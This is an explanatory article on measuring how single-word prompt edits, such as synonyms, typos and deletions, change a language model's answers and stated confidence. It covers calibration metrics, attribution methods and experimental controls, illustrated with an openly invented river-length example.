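# How changing single words in a prompt affects a language model's answers and stated confidence

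## What is changed and what is measured

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and writes text in reply. Swapping one word in the prompt for a synonym, or misspelling it, sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. Sometimes the answer stays the same but the model states a different level of confidence. Researchers study these effects by making a small, deliberate change to a prompt (an edit, or perturbation) and comparing the output before and after. The comparison is hard because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and because "confidence" can mean several quantities that can differ from one another.

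An example prompt is "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Dnieper? Give your answer and the probability, from 0 to 100, that it is correct." The right answer is the Danube. Changing "longer" to "lengthier" keeps the question's meaning, while changing it to "shorter" reverses the meaning and makes the Dnieper the right answer. The example is made up, and all the figures attached to it, here and in later sections, are invented to show the arithmetic.

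### From a prompt to an answer

Language models work on tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token in its Claude models is about 3.5 English characters. Common words tend to be single tokens, while unfamiliar strings break into smaller pieces, so a one-letter misspelling can change several tokens.

The model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, based on the tokens so far. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A decoding procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the process for the next token. Every word of the prompt is part of the input at each step.

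Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to its probability, and this is why one prompt can give different answers. The temperature, $T$, controls how much the draw favours the likeliest tokens. It divides each logit $z$ before the softmax, in the form that *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) sets out:

$$P_T(t_i) = \frac{\exp(z(t_i)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z(t_j)/T)}$$

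Suppose only two tokens have a real chance of coming next in the river example: "Danube" with probability 0.80 and "Dnieper" with 0.20, or odds of 4 to 1. At a temperature of 1 these probabilities are unchanged, and about 80 runs in 100 answer "Danube". Dividing the logits by $T$ raises the odds to the power $1/T$, so they become 16 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5 (a probability of 0.94 for "Danube") and 2 to 1 at a temperature of 2 (0.67). Temperature never changes the order of the tokens. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore treats it as a setting of the decoding procedure, with no effect on what the model knows. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) had models choose travel destinations for three airports and two traveller profiles. As expected, the entropy of the choices (a measure of how spread out they are) rose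 with temperature in all six settings.

Sampling makes it hard to tell whether an edit changed the model's answers. When the answers split 80 to 20, two runs of the *unchanged* river prompt disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). An experimenter who runs the original and edited prompts once each, and sees "Danube" become "Dnieper", has learned very little. Experimenters therefore need repeated sampling and statistical tests.

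Setting the temperature to 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, removes the randomness of sampling but has two drawbacks. First, it hides most of what an edit does. An edit that lowers the probability of "Danube" from 0.80 to 0.55 leaves the greedy answer unchanged, while one that lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49 flips it. Second, the output can still vary. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* attributes the remaining variation to rounding in the graphics processors that run the models. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* accepts that rounding makes the order of additions matter, but argues that this is only half of the explanation, since the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one processor, gave results identical to the last bit. The other half is the varying load on the server. Servers process many users' requests in one batch, and the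 size of the batch, which no single user controls, affects the order of the additions. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable.

Many evaluators cannot choose the temperature. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 supports setting the temperature and accessing token probabilities only when its reasoning is switched off. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), setting a temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic also rejects any non-default value on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Evaluators testing such models have to use the provider's sampling settings and average over runs.

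### Three kinds of confidence

**Stated confidence** is the level of certainty that the model gives in its reply, as a number or a phrase. For example, it might answer "Danube" and then write "90". Papers also call it verbalised or verbal confidence. The model generates the number as tokens, like any other text, so the number can also differ from run to run.

**Token probability** comes from the model's output distribution, so it can be measured without asking the model about its confidence. In the river example it is the 0.80 on "Danube". This is the probability that the model will *write* "Danube" at that point, which need not equal the probability that "Danube" is correct. If an answer has several tokens, the evaluator must choose how to combine their probabilities. For example, if the tokenizer splits the name into two pieces with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.98, their product is 0.78,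 but their geometric mean, which many researchers prefer because it does not penalise long answers, is 0.89. Token probability also depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed across four question sets and measured the token probability after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability. A one-word edit is a much smaller change, but it also alters the text on which the token probability depends.

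**Agreement** is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) lists it, as "consistency-based methods", among five common approaches to estimating confidence. If the model answers immediately with a single token at a temperature of 1, agreement estimates the token probability, so a probability of 0.8 for "Danube" means that about 80 runs in 100 give that answer. Agreement and token probability can differ when the model reasons before it answers. Each run may end with a token probability near 0.99 for whichever river its reasoning settled on, while the runs still split 80 to 20.

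On a single question, a model can have a stated confidence of 90%, a final token probability of 99% and 80% agreement among its sampled answers, and all three measurements can be correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn against treating stated confidence and token probability as interchangeable, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. They add behavioural signals, such as hedging or refusing to answer, which people also read as signs of doubt. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) scores token-based, stated and sampling-based confidence side by side with the same metrics. This seems the right practice, because readers need to know which kind of confidence a result concerns in order to interpret it.

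### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers 70% confidence, seven in ten of them are right. Calibration can only be judged across many answers. We can't tell from the river question alone whether a confidence of 90 was well calibrated, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

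$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers twenty questions. It states 90% confidence on ten and gets seven right, and it states 60% on the other ten and gets five right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.10. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.15, where zero would be perfect calibration.

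The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counted as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. Of the twenty river answers, twelve are right and eight are wrong, which makes 96 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 35 pairs and the lower in 15, and the other 46 are ties, so the AUROC is 58/96, or 0.60.

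A score can do well on one measure and fail on the other. The table uses the same twenty answers throughout and varies only the model's stated confidence. The last column shows the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A lower Brier score is better.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
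| 90 on ten answers, 60 on ten | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.255 |
| 60 on all twenty | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 99 on the twelve right, 95 on the eight wrong | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.361 |

A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60 is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. *CALIBER* (2026) cautions against reading ECE alone for this reason. The pattern in the bottom row also occurs in real models. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports confidence that separated right answers from wrong ones well but had a high ECE. Poor ranking seems worse than poor calibration. A user who knows that 99 means right and 95 means wrong can relabel the numbers, and any relabelling that keeps their order leaves AUROC unchanged. If a model always states the same number, relabelling it adds no information about which answers are right.

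ECE also depends somewhat on the bins. With bins narrow enough to separate 95 from 99, the 0.37 becomes 0.39. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify their choice of bins, though the choice made little practical difference in Kim and Kang's work. Switching to another way of estimating calibration error moved their gap between stated and token confidence by at most 0.027, compared with 0.287 for changing the preceding text.

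A confidence score can do well on both calibration and ranking over a whole dataset even if it ignores the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated a score based only on how hard each question was. Across 100,000 questions with ten answers each, it had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a score would give "Danube" and "Dnieper" the same confidence as answers to the same question. Changing words in the prompt and measuring what changes in the output is a more direct test for this defect.

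### The four possible results of an edit

An edit may change the model's answer, its stated confidence, both, or neither. Which of these outcomes is desirable depends on how the edit affects the question's meaning. The table assumes that the model answered "Danube" to the original question.

| Result | "longer" becomes "lengthier" | "longer" becomes "shorter" |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, same confidence | Desirable | Wrong answer, no warning |
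| Same answer, different confidence | Undesirable: wording alone moved the confidence | Wrong answer, though a fall in confidence is a warning |
| Different answer, same confidence | Wrong answer, no warning | Desirable |
| Different answer, different confidence | Wrong answer, though a fall in confidence is a warning | Right answer, but the shift in confidence needs explaining |

The column for "lengthier" follows what Xia and colleagues call robustness, the principle that if two prompts mean the same and produce equivalent answers, the confidence should agree to within a small tolerance. If the original answer had been "Dnieper", an edit that changed it to "Danube" would raise accuracy but still be a sign of instability, because the question's meaning had not changed.

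Changing "longer" to "shorter" should change the answer from "Danube" to "Dnieper" but leave the stated confidence the same. If there is a 90% chance that the Danube is the longer river, there is a 90% chance that the Dnieper is the shorter one, so a coherent model would state 90 both times. This holds only because there are two rivers and they are not equally long. With three rivers, which is longest and which is shortest are separate questions, and the confidence could reasonably differ. Xia and colleagues also ask for sensitivity, meaning that answers with different meanings should receive different confidence, but this applies to rival answers to the same question, and here the question has changed too.

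Some edits fit neither column. Deleting "longer" leaves a question with no definite answer, so the model's confidence should ideally fall. The table's yes-or-no form is also a simplification. When answers are sampled, an edit might reduce "Danube" from 80 runs in 100 to 60. It would still be the most common answer, but by a smaller margin, and an evaluator has to decide whether to report that as a change.

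### Who needs these measurements

Evaluators need to measure how wording affects both answers and stated confidence because a benchmark score obtained with one wording may not hold for another, and published accuracy figures seldom come with confidence measurements. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

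The other group is people who act on a model's stated confidence, such as a patient or lawyer deciding whether to check an answer, or a developer whose software uses the number to choose between acting and asking a person. Suppose the software accepts any answer with a stated confidence of 85 or more. If the model states 90 when the question says "longer" and 80 when it says "lengthier", the software accepts the first answer and holds the second for review, although both questions mean the same thing and the answer to both is the Danube.

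## Choosing which words to change and how

Changing one word of a prompt usually changes several things. Replacing "longer" with "lengthier" in the river question keeps the meaning but uses a rarer word. Deleting "longer" removes the property being compared and makes the sentence ungrammatical. If the answer then switches from "Danube" to "Dnieper", the experimenter has to work out which of these changes could be responsible, so the choice of edit largely determines what the result can show.

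### Seven kinds of edit

The table applies seven common edits to the word "longer".

| Edit | Result | What it tests | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Which river is, the Danube or the Dnieper? | Whether the answer depends on the word | Grammar, length, often the question itself |
| Masking | Which river is ___, the Danube or the Dnieper? | The same, with the word's position kept | The model may react to the placeholder |
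| Synonym | "lengthier" | Whether wording matters when meaning is fixed | Rarity, tone, shades of meaning |
| Nearest neighbour in embedding space | perhaps "shorter" | How the output responds to a word with similar uses | Meaning, even to its opposite |
| Typo | "lomger" | Whether the model recovers the intended word | The split into tokens; sometimes the word itself |
| Swap of adjacent words | Which river longer is, ... | Whether the model relies on word order | Grammar, and sometimes who did what |
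| Inserted irrelevant word | Which river is table longer, ... | Whether the model ignores stray material | Grammar, length, unintended hints |

Automatic sources of synonyms also return words with other meanings, so swapping in a synonym is a less clean edit than it looks. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn, 2025) took replacements from a Polish database of word relations, which lists broader terms and names of parts alongside true synonyms. In the river question, replacing "river" with the broader term "waterway" does little harm, but replacing it with the name of a part, such as "mouth", would produce a different question.

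Replacing a word with one of its embedding neighbours is riskier because the new word may change the meaning. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word or token inside a model, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. Opposites occur in similar contexts, so the nearest neighbour of "longer" may well be "shorter". The nearest neighbour of "Danube" may be another river.

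Deletions, insertions and swaps mostly produce bad English. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) used them to create ungrammatical sentences. It inserted or deleted one to five tokens at random, or shuffled five neighbouring ones, and a judging model rated 93.72% of the resulting sentences ungrammatical in a sample of 5,000 pairs. A one-word edit is smaller, but it has the same side effect. An inserted word that fits the grammar may still change what a question implies. For example, "Which river is *actually* longer" hints that the obvious answer is wrong.

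Experimenters also differ in how they pick the words. Some edit every word in turn and some pick at random. Others target the words that most affect the model's output, which they may find with leave-one-out scores or, as Chrabąszcz and colleagues did, with a small substitute model. Targeted edits will tend to do more damage than ordinary typos. The number of edits varies too. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a framework for rerunning existing benchmarks with altered prompts, gives each word a 50% chance of a typo by default. In the nine-word river question that would mean four or five misspelt words, so its headline typo results do not measure the effect of a single typo.

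### How a typo reaches the model

A small typo can split a word that was one token into several. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young" with an extra letter, "youneg", which becomes two tokens, "you" and "neg". The split depends on the tokenizer. In *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), "doctor" misspelled as "doctro" becomes "doct" and "ro" with GPT-4o's tokenizer, and "do", "ct" and "ro" with Llama 3.2's. The model no longer receives the token for "doctor" and has to work out the word from these fragments.

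A typo changes both a word's spelling and its tokens. To separate the two effects, Tsuji and colleagues built a control set that keeps the correct spelling but forces an unusual split, such as "y" and "oung". Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison inside Llama2-7B in *From Tokens to Words*. They fed the model words split into several tokens, took its internal state at the last token, and checked whether the closest entry in its vocabulary was the original word. In the best layer, this worked for more than 80% of artificially split words with correct spelling but only about 40% of words with a typo, so the misspelling was a larger obstacle than the split alone.

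Other evidence on whether splitting matters is mixed. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that models generally did better when no word in the input was split. This is a correlation, and texts with split words may be harder because tokenizers split rare words more often. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that models with only pretraining produced incoherent text after an unusual split, whereas models further trained to follow instructions could handle such splits.

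A better-controlled experiment by Altıntaş and colleagues suggests that splitting words into more tokens is only part of the reason typos hurt accuracy. They trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers. One of them, ByT5, reads text byte by byte, so "doctro" is the same six bytes as "doctor" with the last two swapped. If splitting were the main problem, this model should have handled typos best. It lost 17% of its accuracy on English typos, against an average of 15% for all fourteen, though it did better than average on some other kinds of noise, including deleted characters. Changing "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is" also made six of the fourteen models answer wrongly, although both are whole words with their own tokens.

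The "weak" example shows another danger: a typo can create a different real word. Chrabąszcz and colleagues point out that in Polish, a missing accent turns the word for "angle" into the word for "executioner". In the river question, hitting the key next to "o" turns "longer" into "linger", and a similar slip turns "river" into "rover". To test spelling alone, an experimenter should use misspellings that aren't real words, such as "lomger".

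Most single typos do no visible harm. Tsuji and colleagues chose definitions from which Gemma 2 models could correctly name the word being defined, then added one random character to the most important token in each definition. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for the 2-billion-parameter model, 93% for the 9-billion model and 95% for the 27-billion model.

### Deletion and input reduction

The main problem with deletion is that it may make the prompt ungrammatical or change the question. Without "longer", the river question has no right answer, so a switch to "Dnieper" is not an error.

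An *unchanged* answer is also hard to interpret. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) showed this before today's language models existed. Its method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the least important remaining word for as long as the model's answer stays the same. The researchers applied it to models for three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about an image, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The shortest inputs that preserved the answer averaged only 2.3, 2.3 and 1.5 words, respectively.

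Feng and colleagues could cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model still picked the right phrase from the paragraph. Its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Another question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph gave the practice grounds of two teams. The first word they removed was "Broncos". No reader could then tell which team the question meant, but the model kept the right answer and its confidence barely changed. When people were given the reduced inputs, their score fell from 81 to 32 out of 100 on the paragraph task and from 76 to 41 on the image task.

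Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because nothing in training had taught the models to be unsure about nonsense. When they trained the models to be uncertain on reduced inputs, the shortest question that still got the same answer in the paragraph task grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. The models were small networks built for single tasks, and "confidence" here means the probability they assigned to an answer. They could also still see the full paragraph or image, so they could guess at whatever looked most like an answer. The results are weak evidence of how a current model would behave, but the warning about method still applies. A model that answers "Danube" with and without the word "longer" may be robust, or it may never have used the word.

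### Averaging over a token's possible values

Instead of removing a token, an experimenter can treat it as unknown. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep the prompt at its full length and average over every token that could have stood in the position. For the token at position $\mu$ of prompt $p$, and a response $r$, their score is

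$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_v P(r \mid p_{\mu \to v})\, B(v)}$$

Here $p_{\mu \to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ in that position, and $B(v)$ is the probability of finding $v$ there, given the rest of the prompt. Language models predict each token only from the tokens before it, so Shilpika and colleagues calculate $B(v)$ with Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of $v$ after the earlier tokens by the probability of the later tokens once $v$ is in place, then scale the results to add up to 1.

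Suppose only three tokens are plausible in place of "longer": "longer" itself with probability 0.6, and "shorter" and "wider" with probability 0.2 each. If the model answers "Danube" with probability 0.80, 0.25 and 0.70 respectively, the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.67, and the score is log(0.80/0.67), or about 0.18. A positive score means the actual word made "Danube" more likely than a typical alternative would have.

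Averaging over possible replacements avoids most of the broken sentences that deletion produces, because ungrammatical alternatives get little weight. But if the rest of the prompt makes a word almost certain, the average consists mostly of that word and the score is close to zero, even if deleting the word would disrupt the model's answer. The average also includes words that change the meaning, such as "shorter", along with any synonyms, so the score measures how much the word contributes to the answer and cannot test whether rewording is harmless.

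The method needs the probabilities of prompt tokens as well as answer tokens, which in practice means running the model locally. A full sum requires a calculation for every token in the vocabulary, and some tokenizers have more than 256,000. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) describes an earlier version that skipped unlikely tokens to reduce the computation and took the weights from BERT, a separate model trained to fill in blanks.

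Shilpika and colleagues tested eight models, all with fewer than two billion parameters, on only seven prompts, so the evidence is limited. In one case, working with tokens complicated the results. A prompt began with the label "Passage", which the tokenizer split into "Pass" and "age". The second token had a negative score, and one of the alternatives the model preferred was "entence". Changing the label to either "Sentence" or the non-word "Passentence" turned a muddled reply into a clear one.

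Masking is a compromise that takes less computation. *PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) masks one token at a time and adds up the effects to score whole words or larger parts of the prompt. BERT was trained with mask tokens, but most chat models were not, and they may respond to a blank by trying to fill it in.

### Checking that an edit keeps the meaning

An experimenter who substitutes synonyms or adds typos has to show that the question still means the same thing. The usual methods are to ask people, ask another language model, use an entailment model, or compare embeddings.

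Romanou and colleagues tried several of these. They count an edit as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. Three experts checked the four riskiest edits: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. They reviewed 35 examples for each combination of benchmark and edit. GPT-5 checked 100 examples for each combination and found five failures in 2,400, so the paper reports that 99.8% preserved meaning. In the failures, the edit damaged words that the question's logic depends on, for example by breaking "greater than" or removing "of" or "to" between quantities.

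However, the 99.8% figure comes from the judging model, whose raw agreement with the experts was 94%. If both figures concern the same yes-or-no label, the experts must have found lost information much more often than the model did. A judging model may also make the same mistakes as the model under test, or read a typo as the intended word without flagging the error. People do this too, especially when they see the original beside the edited version.

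The definition of "same meaning" causes a further problem for research on confidence. Changing "longer" to "larger" leaves the Danube as the right answer, since it also carries more water and drains a larger area. This edit would meet Romanou and colleagues' standard, but it changes the question, and a model could reasonably be more confident about one version than the other. Studies of confidence need a stricter test, such as whether a well-informed person would give the same answer to both versions and be equally sure of it.

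An entailment model predicts whether one statement follows from another. If two versions of a prompt each imply the other, they should mean the same thing. The experimenter first has to rewrite questions as statements ("The Danube is longer than the Dnieper"), and the model may misclassify two sentences that share nearly all their words. The entailment model in Feng and colleagues' study still output "contradiction" after they cut one of the two sentences to the single word "dancing". Newer models are probably better, but an experimenter should first test them on pairs such as "longer" and "shorter".

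Embedding similarity is the weakest check that an edit has preserved a prompt's meaning. Romanou and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.962 between original and edited prompts, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. But two prompts that differ in one word out of many will usually score high, even when that word reverses the meaning. Dong and colleagues wanted replacements that changed the meaning, so they accepted only those that brought similarity below 0.7. This seems a safer use, since a low score is better evidence that the meaning changed than a high score is that it stayed the same.

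### Which part of the prompt to edit

The river prompt has three parts: the question, the instruction ("Give your answer"), and the confidence request ("and the probability, from 0 to 100, that it is correct"). Editing the question tests how the model handles its content. Editing the other two parts can change the form of the reply or the meaning of the stated probability, even if the model's assessment of the rivers stays the same.

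*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) put typos only in the text of each problem and left the system prompt and answer-format markers unchanged. Dong and colleagues scored the instruction and the text under discussion separately to see which had more influence. Romanou and colleagues found a case where this distinction does not hold. When they split words in coding problems, models copied the broken spelling into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs failed their tests even though the intended logic was sound.

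Changing "probability" to "likelihood" in the confidence request should make no difference. Changing "100" to "10" alters the scale, so the experimenter has to convert the numbers before comparing them. Editing the confidence request can also change the answer, so experimenters should edit one part of the prompt at a time and record both the answer and the confidence each time.

### Control edits

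A test of edits that preserve meaning also needs an edit that changes it, such as replacing "longer" with "shorter". If the answer stays the same after that edit, the model is not using the word properly, so an unchanged answer when "lengthier" replaces "longer" is not evidence of robustness. In the confidence request, the equivalent edit replaces "correct" with "wrong", which should turn a stated 90 into 10.

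The other essential control is to run the original prompt again, unedited, as many times as each edited prompt. Suppose the model answers "Danube" in 80 of the first 100 runs and 77 of the 100 repeat runs, then in 74 with "lengthier" and 22 with "shorter". Reversing the meaning with "shorter" clearly has an effect. The drop of six with "lengthier" is less convincing because the count fell by three without any edit, and a statistical test is needed to judge whether it is more than chance. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they treat their estimate of variation due to wording as an upper bound that may include random variation.

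Where the experimenter controls the tokenizer, the correctly spelt but unusually split word is a useful third control for typos.

### The nine words of the river question

The table lists the closest replacement for each word of the question, and what is left if the word is deleted.

| Word | Closest replacement | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Which | What | Bad grammar, same question |
| river | waterway | Good English, same question |
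| is | none | Bad grammar, same question |
| longer | lengthier | Nothing to compare |
| the (first) | none | Slightly odd, same question |
| Danube | Donau | Only one river named |
| or | none | Bad grammar, same question |
| the (second) | none | Slightly odd, same question |
| Dnieper | Dnipro | Unfinished question |

Six of the nine deletions leave a question that a reader can still answer, though only deleting "river" leaves normal English. The other three delete "longer", "Danube" or "Dnieper", so a changed answer would not count as an error.

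The replacements also have weaknesses. "Donau" is the German name of the Danube, so it tests knowledge of another language, and the model may write either name in its answer. "Dnipro" is the Ukrainian name of the Dnieper but also the name of a city. Four of the words have no good replacement, so typos are the main way to test them without changing the question. Typos also vary in severity. Altıntaş and colleagues note that a tokenizer trained on web text is more likely to have a single token for a common typo such as "teh".

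A full test of the question would use nine deletions, nine typos, five replacements, the change to "shorter", the original and its repeat. That is 26 prompts, or 2,600 replies at 100 runs each.

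## Scoring how much each word matters

The simplest way to rank the words of a prompt is to score each one by its leave-one-out influence, the change in the model's output when that word is removed. This score can mislead when words repeat each other's information or only have an effect together. Other scores handle such cases better, but most need many more runs of the model.

### Leave-one-out influence

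With access to token probabilities, the experimenter doesn't need a new reply for each edit. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, keep the original response and measure how probable it remains:

1. Run the full prompt and save the response.
2. Feed the prompt and the saved response back to the model, and average the log-probabilities that it assigns to the response's tokens.
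3. Delete one word from the prompt, keep the response the same, and compute the average again.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages, put the word back, and move on to the next one.

The log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole response, $R$. For a response of $m$ tokens and a prompt $C$, the average is therefore

$$L(C) = \frac{\log P(R \mid C)}{m}$$

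and the influence of word $k$ in prompt $X$ is $\Delta_k = |L(X^{\setminus k}) - L(X)|$, where $X^{\setminus k}$ is the prompt without that word.

Suppose the average is −0.40 for the full river prompt and −0.95 without "longer". The influence of "longer" is then 0.55. Without the first "the", the average is −0.42, so the influence of "the" is only 0.02. A difference of 0.55 means that each token of the response is, on average, 58% as probable as with the full prompt ($e^{-0.55}$). These reductions multiply, so a ten-token response becomes about 245 times less probable.

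Taking the absolute value hides the direction of the change. If deleting "Give" raised the average to −0.31, "Give" would have an influence of 0.09, even though the response became more probable without it. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) keeps the sign, which seems more informative. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a software library that adds up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them. Sums tend to be larger for longer responses, so they are harder to compare between prompts.

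The method needs one pass through the model for the full prompt and one for each deletion, or 24 passes for the 23 words of the river prompt. Jiang and colleagues ran these passes as a batch. With the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen-3.5-4B, scoring took 1.9 seconds per question, compared with 3.4 seconds to generate the response. *AttriBoT* (2024) saves more time by computing the scores on a smaller model, but those scores match the larger model's less closely.

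### Scoring words without probabilities

When a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, the experimenter can run each prompt many times and compare how often each answer occurs, or compare the average stated confidence. A word can score high on one measure and low on the other, as in these invented results from 100 runs of each prompt:

| Prompt | "Danube" answers | Mean stated confidence | Change in answers | Change in confidence |
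|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 80 | 88 | – | – |
| Without "longer" | 56 | 86 | 24 | 2 |
| Without "correct" | 79 | 70 | 1 | 18 |
| Without the first "the" | 79 | 88 | 1 | 0 |

Without "longer", the prompt doesn't specify which property of the rivers to compare. The model often picks one other than length but states just as much confidence. Without "correct", the question about the rivers is intact, but the prompt no longer specifies what the probability refers to. An experimenter who recorded only answers would conclude that "correct" has no effect.

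The average confidence can also hide a change, because it combines confidence in "Danube" with confidence in "Dnieper". Reporting a separate average for each answer is safer. Both kinds of score contain sampling noise, so a difference of one answer in 100 does not by itself show that a word matters.

Other scores are possible. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) scores each reply 1 if correct and 0 if not. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) compares the embedding of each new reply with that of the original reply. This suits long answers but would work poorly for the river question, since "The Danube is longer" and "The Dnieper is longer" are likely to have similar embeddings. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model on prompts and replies to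 predict which parts of a prompt mattered. That model scores whole sentences, so it can't score a single word.

### When only the phrasing changes

A score based on a fixed response measures the probability of that exact text, so it can change when the model gives the same answer in different words.

Suppose the saved response is "The Danube", which is two tokens long. With the full prompt, the model writes "The Danube" with probability 0.60, "Danube" with 0.20 and "Dnieper" with 0.20. Deleting "Which" makes the model terser, and the first two probabilities swap. The model still chooses the Danube 80% of the time, but the saved response is now a third as probable, so its log-probability has fallen by 1.10, or 0.55 per token. "Which" would get the same score as "longer" did above, though it has no effect on the answer.

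Jiang and colleagues blocked the direct influence of one prompt word inside Qwen-3.5-4B and had the model solve the same maths problem again. A judging model found that the reasoning changed in substance, such as a different operation or intermediate number, in 29.4% of cases, and at most in wording in the rest. The final answer changed in 23.0% of cases. The researchers had picked words that the model classed as irrelevant, so changes of substance may be more common for other words.

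The experimenter can avoid the problem by adding up the probabilities of all phrasings of the same answer, or by fixing the start of the reply ("Answer: the") and scoring only the next token. For the river prompt, it also helps to score the answer and the stated confidence separately, because a single average over the whole response mixes the two. Even then, a fall in the probability of the token "90" shows only that the model is less likely to state 90. It might now state 89 or 40, so the experimenter still has to check which numbers the model states.

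### Redundant words and words that act together

Suppose the question is "Which river is longer in length, the Danube or the Dnieper?" Either "longer" or "in length" is enough to specify what to compare. Deleting only one changes nothing, so each gets a leave-one-out score of zero. Deleting both removes the basis for comparison, so the model's answer becomes a guess.

The opposite happens in "Which river is not shorter, the Danube or the Dnieper?", where "not" and "shorter" have the right meaning only together. The table gives invented probabilities of the answer "Danube" for both versions of the question.

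| Pair of parts | Both present | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "longer" + "in length" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| "not" + "shorter" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Each pair raises the probability by 0.30 compared with having neither part. Leave-one-out scores add up to zero for the first pair and to 0.90 for the second, where deleting "not" lowers the probability by 0.60 and deleting "shorter" lowers it by 0.30.

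Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *XPROMPT*, give the example "Write a story about a doctor and his patient." The model can infer the doctor from the patient and the patient from the doctor, so deleting either has little effect, and leave-one-out scoring ranks "his" highest. Their method instead searches for the set of words that most reduces the probability of the original response when masked together. With the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B and prompts based on news articles, they masked the three tokens that each method ranked highest. The original response kept 91% of its probability with the leave-one-out choices, 60% with the joint choices and 94% with three random tokens. The joint search had an advantage on this measure because it was designed to minimise this probability, but masking its choices also made newly generated responses differ more from the originals. The gap in probability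 was smaller with another model, Vicuna-7B (38% for leave-one-out and 32% for the joint search).

Chang and colleagues also report that their search took about 15 seconds per prompt, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for leave-one-out. The difference seems to depend on their software, because Jiang and colleagues scored a prompt in 13.6 seconds on a larger model, though on different hardware.

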